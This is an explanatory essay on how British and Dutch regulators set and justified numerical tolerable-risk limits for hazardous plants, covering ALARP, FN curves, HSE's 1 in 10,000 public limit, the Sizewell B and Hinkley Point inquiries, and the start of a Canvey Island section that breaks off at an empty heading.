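# How Tolerable-Risk Criteria for Industrial and Nuclear Hazards Were Justified to the Public

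## What a tolerable-risk criterion is and why it needs public justification

A tolerable-risk criterion is a numerical limit on the chance that a hazardous plant will kill people. British and Dutch authorities began writing down such limits in the late 1970s for chemical works, gas terminals and nuclear power stations. Regulators use them when licensing plants, and planners use them when deciding whether houses may be built next to one. In Britain, the limit for a member of the public is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year from any one large plant.

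Authorities need a figure for tolerable risk because no operator can eliminate the chance of a fatal accident without closing the plant. The plant's electricity or chlorine goes to customers all over the country, while the danger falls mostly on people who live nearby, most of whom never chose it. An authority therefore has to decide on their behalf how small a chance is small enough, and residents can fairly ask where the figure came from. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, acknowledged this in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). HSE wrote that experts owe the public the best technical advice, but that the final judgement also belongs to the people who bear the risk.

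### Measuring the risk

Engineers distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), usually shortened to R2P2, defines a hazard as the potential of something to cause harm, and a risk as the chance that the hazard will harm someone in a specified way. A tank of chlorine is a hazard wherever it stands, but the risk it poses depends on the valves, the wind and who lives downwind.

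A hypothetical plant has only three possible accidents. A fire would kill 2 people, and engineers expect 200 fires per million years of operation (a chance of 1 in 5,000 each year). A toxic gas release would kill 20 people and is expected 20 times per million years. An explosion would kill 200 people and is expected twice per million years.

Individual risk is the yearly chance that the plant kills one specified person. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the formula as the probability of the accident multiplied by the probability of death if the accident happens. If several accidents are possible, one adds the products. Suppose a woman lives at the plant fence, and her chance of dying is 1% in the fire, 20% in the gas release and 50% in the explosion. Her individual risk is 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 in a million per year, or about 1 in 140,000.

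The person used to calculate individual risk is usually hypothetical. In guidance for its inspectors, HSE suggests imagining cases such as a child who never leaves the house closest to the hazard. According to TU Delft, the Dutch convention is to assume an average, unprotected person who stands permanently in one spot. This makes the risk a property of the place, so planners can draw it on a map as contours around the plant.

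Individual risk doesn't measure how many people an accident could kill. If a developer builds a large housing estate beside the invented plant, the woman's risk stays at 7 in a million, although the explosion would kill far more people. Societal risk, the risk of accidents that kill many people at once, accounts for this. The standard way to show it is the FN curve, a graph of the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people.

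F is cumulative, so F for 20 deaths is the sum of the frequencies of all accidents that kill at least 20 people. In the invented plant, these are the gas release and the explosion, which gives 20 + 2 = 22 per million years. The third column below also shows F for 2 and 200 deaths, calculated the same way. The curve is a staircase, and it is flat between 21 and 199 deaths because no accident in the example kills a number of people in that range.

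| Deaths (N) | Accidents that count | F, per million years | Limit on a line of slope −1 | Limit on a line of slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | all three | 222 | 500 | 250 |
| 20 or more | gas release, explosion | 22 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 200 or more | explosion | 2 | 5 | 0.025 |

The last two columns come from criterion lines, which the plant's curve on the same graph should not cross. Each line has the form F = C / N^α. The constant C is the frequency the authority allows for accidents with one or more deaths, set here at 1 in 1,000 per year for both lines. The exponent α determines how fast the limit tightens as N grows. When both axes are in powers of ten, the line is straight and its slope is −α. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer if the slope is −1, and a hundred times rarer if it is −2.

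The invented plant is within the limit set by the gentler line at every death toll. On the steeper line, it passes at 2 deaths but exceeds the limit almost ninefold at 20 and eightyfold at 200. To comply, its operator would have to reduce the explosion's frequency to once in 40 million years, which no amount of operating experience could confirm. The Dutch criterion for industrial plants has this steeper form.

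The choice of slope therefore matters a great deal, and it is a value judgement. In the example, each accident causes an average of 400 deaths per million years, so someone who counts only deaths has no reason to single out the explosion. TU Delft call the slope of −1 risk neutral and the slope of −2 risk averse, and attribute the steeper line to public aversion to large disasters. HSE likewise hold that society minds one accident with ten deaths more than ten accidents with one death each. HSE's nuclear document adds that a disaster also disrupts a district, destroys plant and land, and raises questions of public accountability that scattered deaths do not. This is a better reason than aversion alone and supports some extra strictness, but it doesn't show that the right exponent is 2.

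### ALARP and gross disproportion

British law had a rule about how far an employer must go for safety long before regulators attached numbers to it. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every underground travelling road. An owner who failed to do so could escape civil liability only by proving that avoiding the failure had not been "reasonably practicable", according to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case note by the legal-advice charity CASCAIDr. In 1949 a miner's widow brought the case that settled what those words meant.

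Lord Justice Asquith said in the Court of Appeal that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "in money, time or trouble". The owner is excused only if he can show that the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant next to the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

The duty is now called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", though the statutes say "so far as is reasonably practicable". In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, spending stops once the cost exceeds the benefit, but the Edwards test requires an operator to keep spending until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an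 explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not. HSE disregards whether a particular operator can afford the measure.

The courts have never put a figure on how gross the disproportion must be. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the present British nuclear regulator, wrote in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (October 2025) that there is no definitive legal guidance and that inspectors judge case by case. HSE thinks the permitted disproportion should grow with the risk, but admits that no authoritative case law addresses the question. It is even open to dispute whether the disproportion must be gross, since Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* reports a 2011 ruling, in Baker v Quantum, that it need not be.

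### The three regions

ALARP on its own sets no upper limit on risk. If a plant posed a terrible risk and every remedy was ruinously expensive, its operator could satisfy the Edwards test and carry on. A limit on its own is also inadequate, because an operator who gets just under it has no reason to reduce the risk further.

HSE used both, in a framework called Tolerability of Risk (TOR) that divides risks into three regions. A risk above an upper limit is unacceptable, and the regulator refuses the activity whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. A risk below a much lower limit, which HSE put at 1 in a million per year, is broadly acceptable, and the regulator does not usually ask for further action to reduce it. A risk between the two limits is tolerable if the operator has assessed it properly, keeps it ALARP and reviews it periodically. The risk to the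 woman at the fence, 7 in a million, falls in this middle region.

People often confuse the two boundaries with the legal duty to reduce risk. The boundaries mostly govern what the regulator does, while the duty binds the operator at every level of risk. According to ONR, an operator may therefore have done everything reasonably practicable and still have an unacceptable risk. A risk may also be low enough to attract little regulatory attention even though the operator has not yet met the duty to reduce it.

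HSE's R2P2 also explains why the framework combines different kinds of moral reasoning. The upper limit rests on equity, the idea that everyone has a right to some minimum protection, however useful the plant is to others. Below that limit, the framework weighs costs against lives saved. A purely cost-based rule would set no upper limit on risk, so it would leave a small group of neighbours exposed whenever protecting them was expensive.

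HSE deliberately distinguished "tolerable" risk from "acceptable" risk. It defined tolerating a risk as living with it for the sake of certain benefits, confident that somebody is controlling it, and continuing to reduce it where possible, whereas accepting a risk means taking it pretty well as it is. An operator therefore cannot treat meeting the limit as enough, and the regulator does not have to claim that the neighbours agree to the risk. HSE later stated that a tolerable risk need not be one that everyone would take, or have imposed on them, without reservation.

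That second advantage creates a problem. If the neighbours' agreement doesn't make the risk tolerable, something else must, and HSE proposes the willingness of "society as a whole". But *Taking account of societal concerns about risk*, a research report that HSE itself published, describes society as a collection of groups whose concerns commonly conflict. A household beside the plant and a household two hundred miles away that buys the plant's electricity may want quite different limits, and somebody has to decide between them.

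### Reading consent from behaviour

The revealed-preference approach infers what risks people will accept from the risks they already tolerate, instead of asking them. Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, tried this in 1969. He compared the death rates of activities such as driving, flying and hunting with estimates of their benefits, and concluded that people accept risks roughly a thousand times greater when they take them voluntarily than when others impose them.

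A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences later built a formula on the same idea, and TU Delft set out how it works. The formula takes the risk young men run in traffic, about 1 in 10,000 per year, and multiplies it by a factor for voluntariness and benefit. The factor is 100 for mountain climbing and 0.01 for a factory or a liquefied-gas filling station, which brings the limit for people living nearby to 1 in a million per year. The formula assumes that accident statistics result from society optimising its risks, and so reflect what society finds acceptable.

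Existing death rates are weak evidence of what risks people find acceptable. A death rate can persist because nobody has measured it, or because the people who suffer it have no power to change it. A man who takes a dangerous job in a town with one employer reveals little about what he thinks is fair. Even if the statistics reflected people's choices perfectly, those would be past choices, made with past technology.

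In a 1978 study, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked residents of Oregon to rate thirty activities and technologies. The respondents judged the existing risks of many of them too high, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people accept existing levels of risk. The group's research also showed that people consider more than the death rate. They respond to whether they dread the outcome, whether they can control their exposure, whether they took the risk voluntarily and how well anyone understands it. Slovic argued that these reactions did not come from ignorance alone.

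HSE accepted much of this. It noted that people seem readier to tolerate sudden death from domestic electricity, which then killed about 40 people a year, than something more insidious such as poisoning. R2P2 added the fair distribution of danger to the list of factors that matter. The psychology gives good grounds for setting a stricter limit on a dreaded, imposed risk than on a familiar one, but it can't determine whether the limit should be ten or a thousand times stricter. Someone has to choose that number, and they should explain their choice.

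### Five ways to justify a number

Authorities have offered roughly five kinds of explanation, often several at once.

The most common justification is comparison with everyday risks. HSE's nuclear document has a table of yearly chances of death, from 1 in 100 for rock climbing for five hours every weekend to 1 in 10 million for lightning. The table helps readers picture how small a chance is, but the comparison justifies a new risk only if that risk shares whatever makes the familiar one tolerable. Climbing is tolerable partly because climbers choose it and enjoy it. HSE accepts that the same 1 in 1,000 chance from two hazards does not mean the same thing to everyone.

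An argument from precedent holds that if a government has already allowed a certain level of danger, it should also allow a new plant that is no more dangerous. This has some fairness, since it treats like cases alike. But the argument depends entirely on the earlier decision, and if nobody ever defended that decision properly, repeating it adds no justification. Starr's difficulty therefore applies to official decisions too.

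Engineers know how often valves fail, and physicists know roughly what a dose of radiation does. Their expertise gives them less authority on whether a power station is worth a given number of expected deaths, because that is a value judgement. Value judgements also enter the calculations, through choices about what to count. HSE cites the plan to sink the Brent Spar oil platform at sea as a case where people who did not share the assessors' assumptions could dismiss the result as illegitimate.

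A fair procedure can justify a tolerable-risk limit even when no formula can. The authority tells the people at risk what it proposes and why, gives them a chance to object, and answers their objections with reasons. Most importantly, objections must be able to change the limit, which requires officials to consult people before settling it.

Finally, elected representatives may decide. They can weigh a plant's benefits against its dangers across a whole country, and voters can remove them if they do it badly. HSE ended the nuclear document by leaving that weighing to Parliament and the public. But a majority can vote to put the danger on a minority, which is the best argument for keeping a firm upper limit on individual risk. A parliament can also approve a power station without endorsing, or even noticing, the risk criterion behind it.

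All five are arguments about legitimacy, meaning whether an authority has good enough reasons to impose a risk on people and the standing to do it. Acceptance is a matter of public opinion, which polls can measure, and either can easily exist without the other. People who have never heard of the 1 in 10,000 limit don't protest against it, but their silence is no evidence that they would think it fair. A town may also go on resenting a plant after an inquiry has heard every objection and answered it honestly. Widespread anger still deserves an authority's attention, because it may point to a reason that officials missed.

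## Sizewell B and Hinkley Point: how Britain set limits on individual risk

Britain's limits on individual risk came out of a planning dispute over Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast. The Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), the state body that ran the power stations of England and Wales, applied to build it in the early 1980s. Britain had earlier chosen gas-cooled reactors, but Sizewell B would use a pressurised water reactor, an American design. The government appointed Sir Frank Layfield, a planning barrister, to hold a public inquiry. According to Hansard (1987), the official record of Parliament, he heard 340 days of evidence between January 1983 and March 1985 and had written most of his report by December 1986. The economist John Kay counts 195 witnesses and more than 4,000 letters of objection.

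### Layfield's request

Layfield's *Sizewell B Public Inquiry* (1987) covered criticism of the safety criteria and public confidence as well as the engineering. He recommended that the station go ahead but was unhappy with how little the public could find out about the basis of nuclear regulation. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), the branch of HSE that licensed reactors, had published safety principles for its assessors in 1979. According to HSE's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Plants* (1992), Layfield noted differences between these principles and the CEGB's separate design criteria.

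Layfield wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", a line that HSE later quoted at the start of its document. He asked HSE to publish guidelines on the levels of risk from nuclear power stations that workers and the public could tolerate. He called this a first step, which would give the public, experts and Parliament something definite to comment on.

HSE described the request as a new attitude to industrial risk. Until then, officials had mostly left the subject to experts, many of whom thought the figures were too uncertain and too difficult for the public to understand. Others said openly that most people wanted to believe there was no risk, and that public discussion only provoked objections to things nobody was really bothered about. HSE replied that many people were bothered, and had become more so since Layfield wrote.

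However, Sizewell B received both its consent and its site licence before HSE told the public what level of risk it considered tolerable. The House of Commons debated Layfield's report in February 1987, and Peter Walker, the Energy Secretary, approved the station the following month. By December the NII had issued the site licence, while HSE was still promising a discussion document for the new year (Hansard, 1987). Layfield's first step was completed on 4 February 1988, when HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (Hansard, 1988), too late to help anyone judge the station he had spent four years on.

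HSE issued a revised text in 1992. A working group under its director general, John Rimington, wrote it with advice from seven named outsiders, among them an Oxford psychologist, the director of the National Radiological Protection Board and the chairman of an industrial gas company. None of the seven represented people living near a nuclear station. The text contains only about a paragraph of reasoning for each of its three main risk figures.

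### The limit for workers: 1 in 1,000

HSE started with workers and looked for the highest risk that large groups of them ordinarily ran. It found a yearly chance of death of around 1 in 1,000 in the more dangerous jobs within dangerous industries, such as offshore oil work, coalface mining and roofing. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers, faced a higher risk. HSE admitted that gaps in the statistics made the level hard to estimate precisely. It then adopted 1 in 1,000 as the dividing line between a risk that was just about tolerable for a substantial group of workers over a large part of their working lives and one that was unacceptable for all but fairly exceptional groups.

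This figure is high, since someone who worked at the limit for 40 years would have about a 1 in 25 chance of being killed by the job. HSE put the average yearly risk at roughly 1 in 4,000 in metal manufacturing and mineral extraction, and roughly 1 in 20,000 in manufacturing as a whole. Because HSE used the most dangerous ordinary jobs as its reference, hardly any existing occupation exceeded the limit when HSE set it. A limit derived this way can stop a new industry from being more dangerous than the worst of the old ones, but it gives no reason to think that the roofers' risk was fair.

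HSE wrote that workers "accepted" these risks. This is the revealed-preference argument again, and it has the same weakness as before. HSE had a partial answer, which was that employers pay workers, tell them about the risks and leave them some choice about taking them. That answer is reasonable for a well-paid diver who could do other work, but weak for a roofer who couldn't. In both cases, the ALARP duty still applied to risks below the limit.

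Applying the figure to a reactor also required converting radiation doses into risks of death, because radiation rarely kills nuclear workers immediately but raises their chance of dying of cancer decades later. HSE measured doses in millisieverts (mSv). People in Britain receive an average of about 2 mSv a year from natural sources. HSE estimated that each additional millisievert adds 5 in 100,000 to a person's chance of fatal cancer. The table uses that rate to convert the dose limits of the time into yearly risks.

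| Yearly dose | Where the figure applied in 1992 | Chance of fatal cancer per year of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 50 mSv | Legal limit for workers | 1 in 400 |
| 20 mSv | Limit for workers under new official guidance | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 mSv | Legal limit for the public | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1 mSv | Long-term average that government departments allowed the public | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.1 mSv | Design limit for waste disposal sites | 1 in 200,000 |

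The legal limit for workers thus allowed two and a half times the risk that HSE called just tolerable. International scientists had recently raised their estimate of the harm from radiation, and the authorities had responded with interim guidance that in effect held workers to 20 mSv while they revised the regulations. Actual doses were far lower, averaging about 1 mSv a year in nuclear power stations. One advantage of stating a limit as a chance of death is that regulators can reduce the permitted dose when the science changes, without reconsidering how much risk is tolerable.

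HSE also treated a death from radiation as equal to a death from a fall, although it estimated that a fatal cancer caused by radiation typically shortens life by 15 years and a fatal accident by 35. It acknowledged that this exaggerated the radiation risk. The comparison of nuclear workers with roofers and miners is therefore slightly cautious.

### The limit for the public: 1 in 10,000

HSE derived the public limit from the workers' limit in a single sentence. It argued that if 1 in 1,000 was the most that any worker should face, the maximum for a member of the public from one large plant "could not be less than ten times lower", or 1 in 10,000. Elsewhere in the document, HSE explained that the public should have more protection because workers know about the risks and have some choice, whereas neighbours cannot choose whether to be exposed and some are especially susceptible to harm.

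Those are good reasons for a gap, but they don't show that it should be a factor of ten. HSE worded ten as a minimum, then used that minimum to set the limit. Someone who accepted the whole argument could just as consistently have chosen 1 in 50,000.

The most likely source of the factor of ten is radiation law, where the legal limits of 50 mSv for workers and 5 mSv for the public already differed by that ratio. HSE did not give this as its reason, but it cited those dose limits when explaining why the public needed more protection. Ten was at the lenient end of the available candidates. By 1992 the dose limits used in practice had fallen to 20 mSv and 1 mSv, a ratio of twenty, which would have produced a public risk limit of 1 in 20,000. Chauncey Starr's estimate that people accept about a thousand times more risk when they choose it would have produced a limit of 1 in a million.

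HSE then observed that 1 in 10,000 would "as it happens" equal the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident. The arithmetic is right, since more than 5,000 people a year died on British roads. HSE presented the match as a coincidence and did not use it to derive the limit. It would have been a poor basis for the limit, because road users get to travel in return for the danger, and they face that danger whether or not they live near a plant. A plant operating at the limit would add a risk of the same size for its most exposed neighbour, without the benefit of travel.

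HSE also compared the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year with the general chance of fatal cancer, 1 in 300 a year, which makes the limit look small. Other comparisons make it look larger. HSE put a 20-year-old man's chance of dying within the year, from any cause, at about 1 in 1,100, and a plant at the limit would raise that by about a ninth. Someone who lived next to such a plant for 70 years would have about a 1 in 140 chance of being killed by it.

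The argument starts from a risk that miners and roofers take for wages and derives from it a risk that an authority may impose on a family at home. The factor of ten is the only allowance for the moral difference between the two. Earlier in the same document, HSE wrote that people demand reductions in imposed risks to "very low levels indeed" compared with the risks they accept for themselves. A tenth of the risk in one of the country's most dangerous ordinary jobs is hard to describe as very low.

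HSE's own advice on new housing is another awkward comparison. When a council considers an application to build near a chemical site, HSE works out the chance that a resident would receive a "dangerous dose" of heat, blast or toxic gas, one that could kill susceptible people and would injure or severely distress most others. HSE advised against building homes where this chance was above 1 in 100,000 a year, and against a whole housing estate where it was above 1 in a million. A dangerous dose does not always kill, so the equivalent limits on the risk of death were even lower.

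HSE explained that the housing criteria apply to developments that have not started, which are relatively cheap to stop. A family already living beside a works could therefore face a risk of 1 in 10,000, while HSE would advise against building a house next door at a tenth of that risk. The difference makes economic sense, since refusing permission for a house costs much less than rebuilding a factory. But HSE later defended the upper limit on grounds of equity, as a minimum level of protection owed to everyone. If the limit depends partly on what existing plants would have to spend to meet it, equity is a much better argument for having a limit than for setting it at 1 in 10,000.

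The limit also applies to each plant separately. HSE's nuclear assessors also considered plants one at a time, although a site might contain up to four. They judged that the risk from such a site, a few times higher than from one plant, would still be acceptable, because any plant that met their principles would be well below the limits. That is reasonable for modern reactors, but it does not help a household surrounded by several older works, and HSE stated no limit on the total risk from those works.

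The best defence of the 1 in 10,000 limit is that HSE never intended anyone to face a risk that high. It expected ALARP to bring the risk from most plants below or well below the limit, and it estimated that most people near a nuclear station faced a risk of about 1 in a million. By that estimate, the limit was a hundred times looser than existing nuclear practice and can hardly have constrained the industry HSE wrote it for. It mattered more for older plants in other industries, to which HSE applied it from the start and for which it later wrote a general framework.

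### Broadly acceptable risk: 1 in a million

HSE suggested a lower boundary of 1 in a million a year, as the level at which it would be unreasonable to look for further improvements that cost money. Such a risk would add very little to the ordinary risks of life and is about the same as the chance of being electrocuted at home. HSE conceded that it is "not altogether negligible", but held that it does not worry people or change their behaviour, provided that they gain some benefit and somebody takes proper precautions.

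The proviso matters because people are unworried by household electricity partly thanks to fuses, wiring standards and insulated plugs, which someone had to insist on. Much earlier in the document, HSE had also observed that people seem to tolerate electrocution more readily than insidious hazards, and had listed reasons why many fear radiation in particular. It still used electrocution as a benchmark for radiation, although people's lack of worry about electricity at home is poor evidence that they would be as unworried by a similar risk from a reactor.

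In the NII's assessment principles, HSE gave a better argument for having a lower boundary. It wrote that at some point further study of a plant would take more of inspectors' time than it was worth, because they could do more good elsewhere. This argument concerns how a regulator should use its staff and does not depend on guessing what residents feel. It cannot determine whether the boundary should be 1 in a million or 1 in 3 million. But misplacing the lower boundary matters less than misplacing the upper limit, because the operator's legal duty to reduce risk continues below the boundary.

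### Comparing counted deaths with calculated ones

HSE based the workers' limit on recorded deaths. A new type of reactor has no record of deaths from severe accidents, so engineers have to calculate the risk, using a method called probabilistic safety analysis. They list everything that could go wrong, trace each sequence of failures, and multiply the probabilities of the failures in it.

HSE gave a simplified example in which the main pumps that supply water to the boilers fail once in 100 years of operation. The reactor should then shut down automatically, and the shutdown system fails only once in 100,000 demands. The chance that both fail is 1 in 100 multiplied by 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 10 million a year, which the assessor would normally accept. But the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Two emergency pumps are little better than one if a single power cut stops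 both, so the assessor may insist that one pump run on steam.

HSE wrote that nobody assessing these risks could be completely certain that they had overlooked nothing, and that a calculated chance of 1 in a million should not be taken literally. It means only that the accident is about a hundred times less likely than familiar dangers such as being killed on the road. In 1988 HSE had put the chance of an uncontrolled release from plant failure alone at about 1 in a million a year, then widened the estimate to between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 to allow for factors it could not quantify. By 1992 it thought good design could keep the effect of human error and similar factors on large releases to less than a factor of ten.

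An error of that size would be as large as the gap between the limit for workers and the limit for the public. The calculations are still worth doing because they make designers search systematically for weak points, and HSE's assumptions were generally cautious. But a resident told that a plant meets the limit has to trust the people doing the calculation as well as the limit.

In 1992 the NII turned the tolerability limits into principles for its assessors. A proposed plant had to meet "basic safety limits" before the NII would consider licensing it. Each limit had a matching "basic safety objective", below which assessors did not need to seek further safety improvements. ONR has since replaced the 1992 principles but still applies the tolerability framework.

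### Twenty-four comments

HSE published the 1988 document for comment, and Cecil Parkinson, who had succeeded Walker as Energy Secretary, told MPs that comments were due by 6 May. He added in the same answer (Hansard, 1988) that the Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, would consider the comments before forming its own view. The Commission's nine ordinary members represented employers, employees, local authorities and the public, so it was not a panel of experts.

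Twenty-four organisations and individuals replied within the three months allowed, according to a further answer from Parkinson in Hansard (1988). The Commission also took advice from its standing committee on nuclear safety, and on 26 July its chairman wrote to ministers with the result. The Commission agreed with the committee that the levels of risk proposed for new stations should be tolerable for the present and planned pressurised water reactors, as long as strict and comprehensive regulation continued.

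Neither Parkinson nor HSE, in its 1992 revision, named the people who had commented or described what they had argued. HSE wrote that it had taken account of public comment, but it did not attribute any change to a commenter or explain why it had rejected any objection. Readers of the revision therefore cannot tell whether any of the 24 questioned the factor of ten, or how HSE would have answered. If a fair procedure is supposed to make up for the gaps in the derivation, people need to see the objections and HSE's answers.

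HSE's 1992 text says the comments were published in November 1988, but Michael Spicer, a junior energy minister, told the Commons on 17 February 1989 that they "were published on 9 January" (Hansard, 1989). Spicer's date is more likely to be right, because he gave an exact day less than six weeks later, while HSE was writing more than three years later. HSE may have been remembering when it finished preparing the volume. On either date, the Commission had endorsed the proposed levels months before outsiders could read the comments on them.

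Twenty-four is also far fewer than the 4,000 letters of objection about Sizewell B. People probably find it easier to object to a nearby reactor than to a risk limit that applies to every plant in the country. An authority that consults on the limit separately from any particular plant will hear from few of the people it may one day affect.

### Barnes and the Hinkley Point figures

The document faced a much harder test at the inquiry into the CEGB's next proposal, a pressurised water reactor at Hinkley Point in Somerset. The government had told the Lords in March 1988 that the inquiry would scrutinise the document. HSE gave evidence there, but ministers did not. When the MP Paul Flynn asked whether the Energy Secretary would submit evidence on tolerability for cross-examination, Spicer said no and pointed to HSE's evidence (Hansard, 1989).

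Michael Barnes QC, who conducted the inquiry, reported in 1990. According to HSE, he largely accepted the document as a clear and accurate description of the risks and of the standards HSE applied. He also proposed two figures of his own, both stricter than HSE's.

For members of the public, Barnes proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times lower than HSE's. HSE took him to be saying, in effect, that he could accept Hinkley Point only if nobody's risk exceeded this level, not that the limit should apply to every industrial plant in Britain. HSE therefore kept 1 in 10,000 as the general limit and adopted 1 in 100,000 as a "benchmark" for new nuclear stations.

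A benchmark, as HSE used the term, reflects how much safer than the limit new plants can be as designs improve. The regulator can reasonably expect new plants to match that improvement without closing every older plant that can't. HSE justified this benchmark on the grounds that a new station could broadly achieve it and assessors could measure it. However, HSE estimated that a handful of people near a station might face a risk slightly above 1 in 100,000.

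The distinction between the limit and the benchmark is coherent. A limit can set the least protection that anyone is owed, and good modern practice, which the benchmark reflects, can usually deliver more. But HSE justified the benchmark by what engineers can do, whereas Barnes had asked what risk the public should have to accept. Under the benchmark, the neighbours of a new reactor could expect ten times more protection than HSE's general limit gave to the neighbours of an old reactor or a chemical works. HSE said that some hazards are arguably more acceptable than others, which might justify part of that difference, but it gave no argument for a factor of ten.

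Barnes proposed that the average risk to workers at a plant should not exceed 1 in 5,000. HSE declined to make this a standard of tolerability because an average depends on who is counted. For example, a plant whose 200 radiation workers each face a risk of 1 in 2,500 would fail the test. If the operator also counted 200 office staff who receive no radiation, the average would fall to 1 in 5,000 and the plant would pass, although nobody would be safer. HSE thought the figure was more useful as a check for managers.

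This was a sound objection, though HSE could have answered it by specifying which workers to count. It doesn't look like an excuse to protect power stations, because their radiation workers' average risk was 1 in 10,000 or lower and they would have passed easily. The figure might have caused trouble at other nuclear sites, since HSE reported that average doses at nuclear installations ranged up to about 5 mSv a year, equivalent to a risk of 1 in 4,000.

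Barnes had more visible influence on the numbers than all 24 commenters combined. He had a formal role, heard HSE's witnesses and wrote a report that ministers had to answer. HSE responded to both of his proposals with reasons, but it did so when no new designs were about to be proposed, as it remarked in 1992.

### Critics of the inquiries

Some academics who studied these inquiries thought the inquiries did more to display official rationality than to share decisions. The sociologist Brian Wynne had developed this criticism at an earlier inquiry, in 1977, into expanding nuclear fuel reprocessing at Windscale in Cumbria. In *Science and Law as Conflict-Resolving Institutions*, Wynne (1983) argued that judicial procedure breaks a broad social argument into narrow technical questions that evidence can settle, and loses the original argument in the process.

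His example was Ravenglass, an estuary near the Windscale discharge pipe. Objectors were trying to show that the authorities did not understand or control the contamination well enough to justify a major expansion. They asked a government scientist whether anyone had ever made certain measurements, and he said no. The inspector, a judge named Parker, adjourned the hearing and ordered measurements of contamination in the air. The hurried results were well below official limits, and the objectors were accused of scaremongering. But a few good readings could not resolve their complaint, which was about years of inadequate research.

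Wynne's point applies quite directly to tolerable-risk limits. An objector may doubt that the country needs the station, or that the operator and the inspectorate are competent. A debate about whether the risk is below 1 in 10,000 addresses neither doubt, yet HSE's definition of a tolerable risk includes both a benefit worth having and confidence that somebody is controlling the danger. In January 1987 the chief nuclear inspector told a Commons committee that his staff had to either lower their standards or delay work on new plants, and had chosen to delay. The opposition's energy spokesman, Stanley Orme, quoted this in the debate on Layfield's report and asked why the inspectorate was short of people. A resident could reasonably have cared more about the answer than about the factor of ten.

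Wynne, in *Rationality and Ritual*, his book on Windscale, contrasted true public debate with rituals whose rules and scope are fixed beforehand. Researchers found something similar at Sizewell. For *Sizewell B*, part of a five-year project, O'Riordan, Kemp and Purdue (1988) attended the inquiry's main events and interviewed the leading parties. They estimated that the inquiry cost at least £25 million and asked why the general public had ignored it. Only a handful of people could understand some of the evidence, and the researchers regarded the final political decision as inevitable. *Sizewell B nuclear inquiry*, a journal study of the inquiry's first year, found that the policy on safety review limited examination of many specific design features and encouraged objectors to pursue general issues that were largely insoluble.

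These criticisms apply more strongly to the decisions on the stations than to the tolerability document. The inquiries were not pure ritual, since Layfield's led to the demand that HSE publish its reasoning and Barnes's led to a figure for new reactors that was ten times stricter. But in both cases, people at risk could affect the numbers only by persuading the inspector, a senior lawyer whom the government had appointed.

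When accused of deciding for everyone, HSE replied that it had left the main question, whether the benefits of nuclear power are worth the risks, to Parliament and the public. It was right to do so, because a safety regulator has no mandate to judge whether the country needs a power station and would be a less credible judge of safety if it tried. But the reply answers less of the charge than it seems to, because HSE set the risk limits itself.

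Parliament was also poorly placed to weigh the risks against the benefits. When the Commons debated Sizewell B in February 1987, the tolerability document did not yet exist, and Layfield had closed his hearings before the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Orme complained that the report, at more than 3,000 pages, did not mention Chernobyl. He also said that fuel prices had changed so much that the energy economists who had convinced Layfield nuclear power was cheaper no longer considered that view reliable. Kay later concluded that Sizewell B would have been uneconomic even at twice the 2001 wholesale price of electricity. If he is right, the station failed the part of HSE's definition that concerns benefit, which no calculation of individual risk could test.

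Walker had allowed the Sizewell debate on the understanding that it would not set a precedent, and in 1990 the government announced its consent for Hinkley Point in a parliamentary answer, without holding a similar debate first. That October, Flynn asked the Energy Secretary whether he had considered seeking a debate on Barnes's recommendations before the announcement (Hansard, *Hinkley Point C Inquiry*, 1990).

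## Canvey Island: how one accepted hazard became the British limit on multiple deaths

The limits that HSE drew up after Sizewell B cover the risk to each individual, so a plant can meet them and still be capable of killing several hundred people in one accident. HSE's limit on multiple deaths, published in R2P2 in 2001, is that the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people should not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where thousands of people lived beside gas and oil installations that the government had decided not to close.

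### The installations and the objectors

About 33,000 people lived on Canvey in 1978. The largest single hazard was British Gas's methane terminal, which a junior minister described to the Commons that February (Hansard, 1978). About 50 times a year, a ship brought some 12,000 tonnes of liquefied natural gas (LNG) from Algeria. British Gas kept it at about −160°C in tanks above ground and in four unlined pits, each 130 feet wide and 130 feet deep, with walls of frozen earth. Engineers had expected the ice around the pits to stop spreading when it was about 100 feet thick, but it had reached 120 to 130 feet, and British Gas had installed a barrier of hot-water pipes to keep it away from the tanks.

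If a tank or a ship spilled its LNG, the liquid would evaporate into a flammable cloud that could drift over the houses before it caught fire. About 23,600 people lived within 2 km of the terminal. Texaco and another company, London and Coastal Oil Wharves, had tank farms on the island, and the refineries at Thurrock on the mainland used highly toxic hydrogen fluoride. The only two roads off Canvey met at a single roundabout.

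The political fight began over two more oil refineries that companies had permission to build on the island. Residents had objected at public inquiries and lost. In July 1974 their MP, Sir Bernard Braine, held up the Commons overnight with what he called the longest backbench speech for over a century. The government then held an exploratory inquiry into whether to cancel the permission of one of the companies, United Refineries. The inspector recommended cancelling it, and one of his assessors suggested studying the combined risk from everything in the area. Ministers postponed the decision and asked for the study.

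### Two studies and a falling estimate

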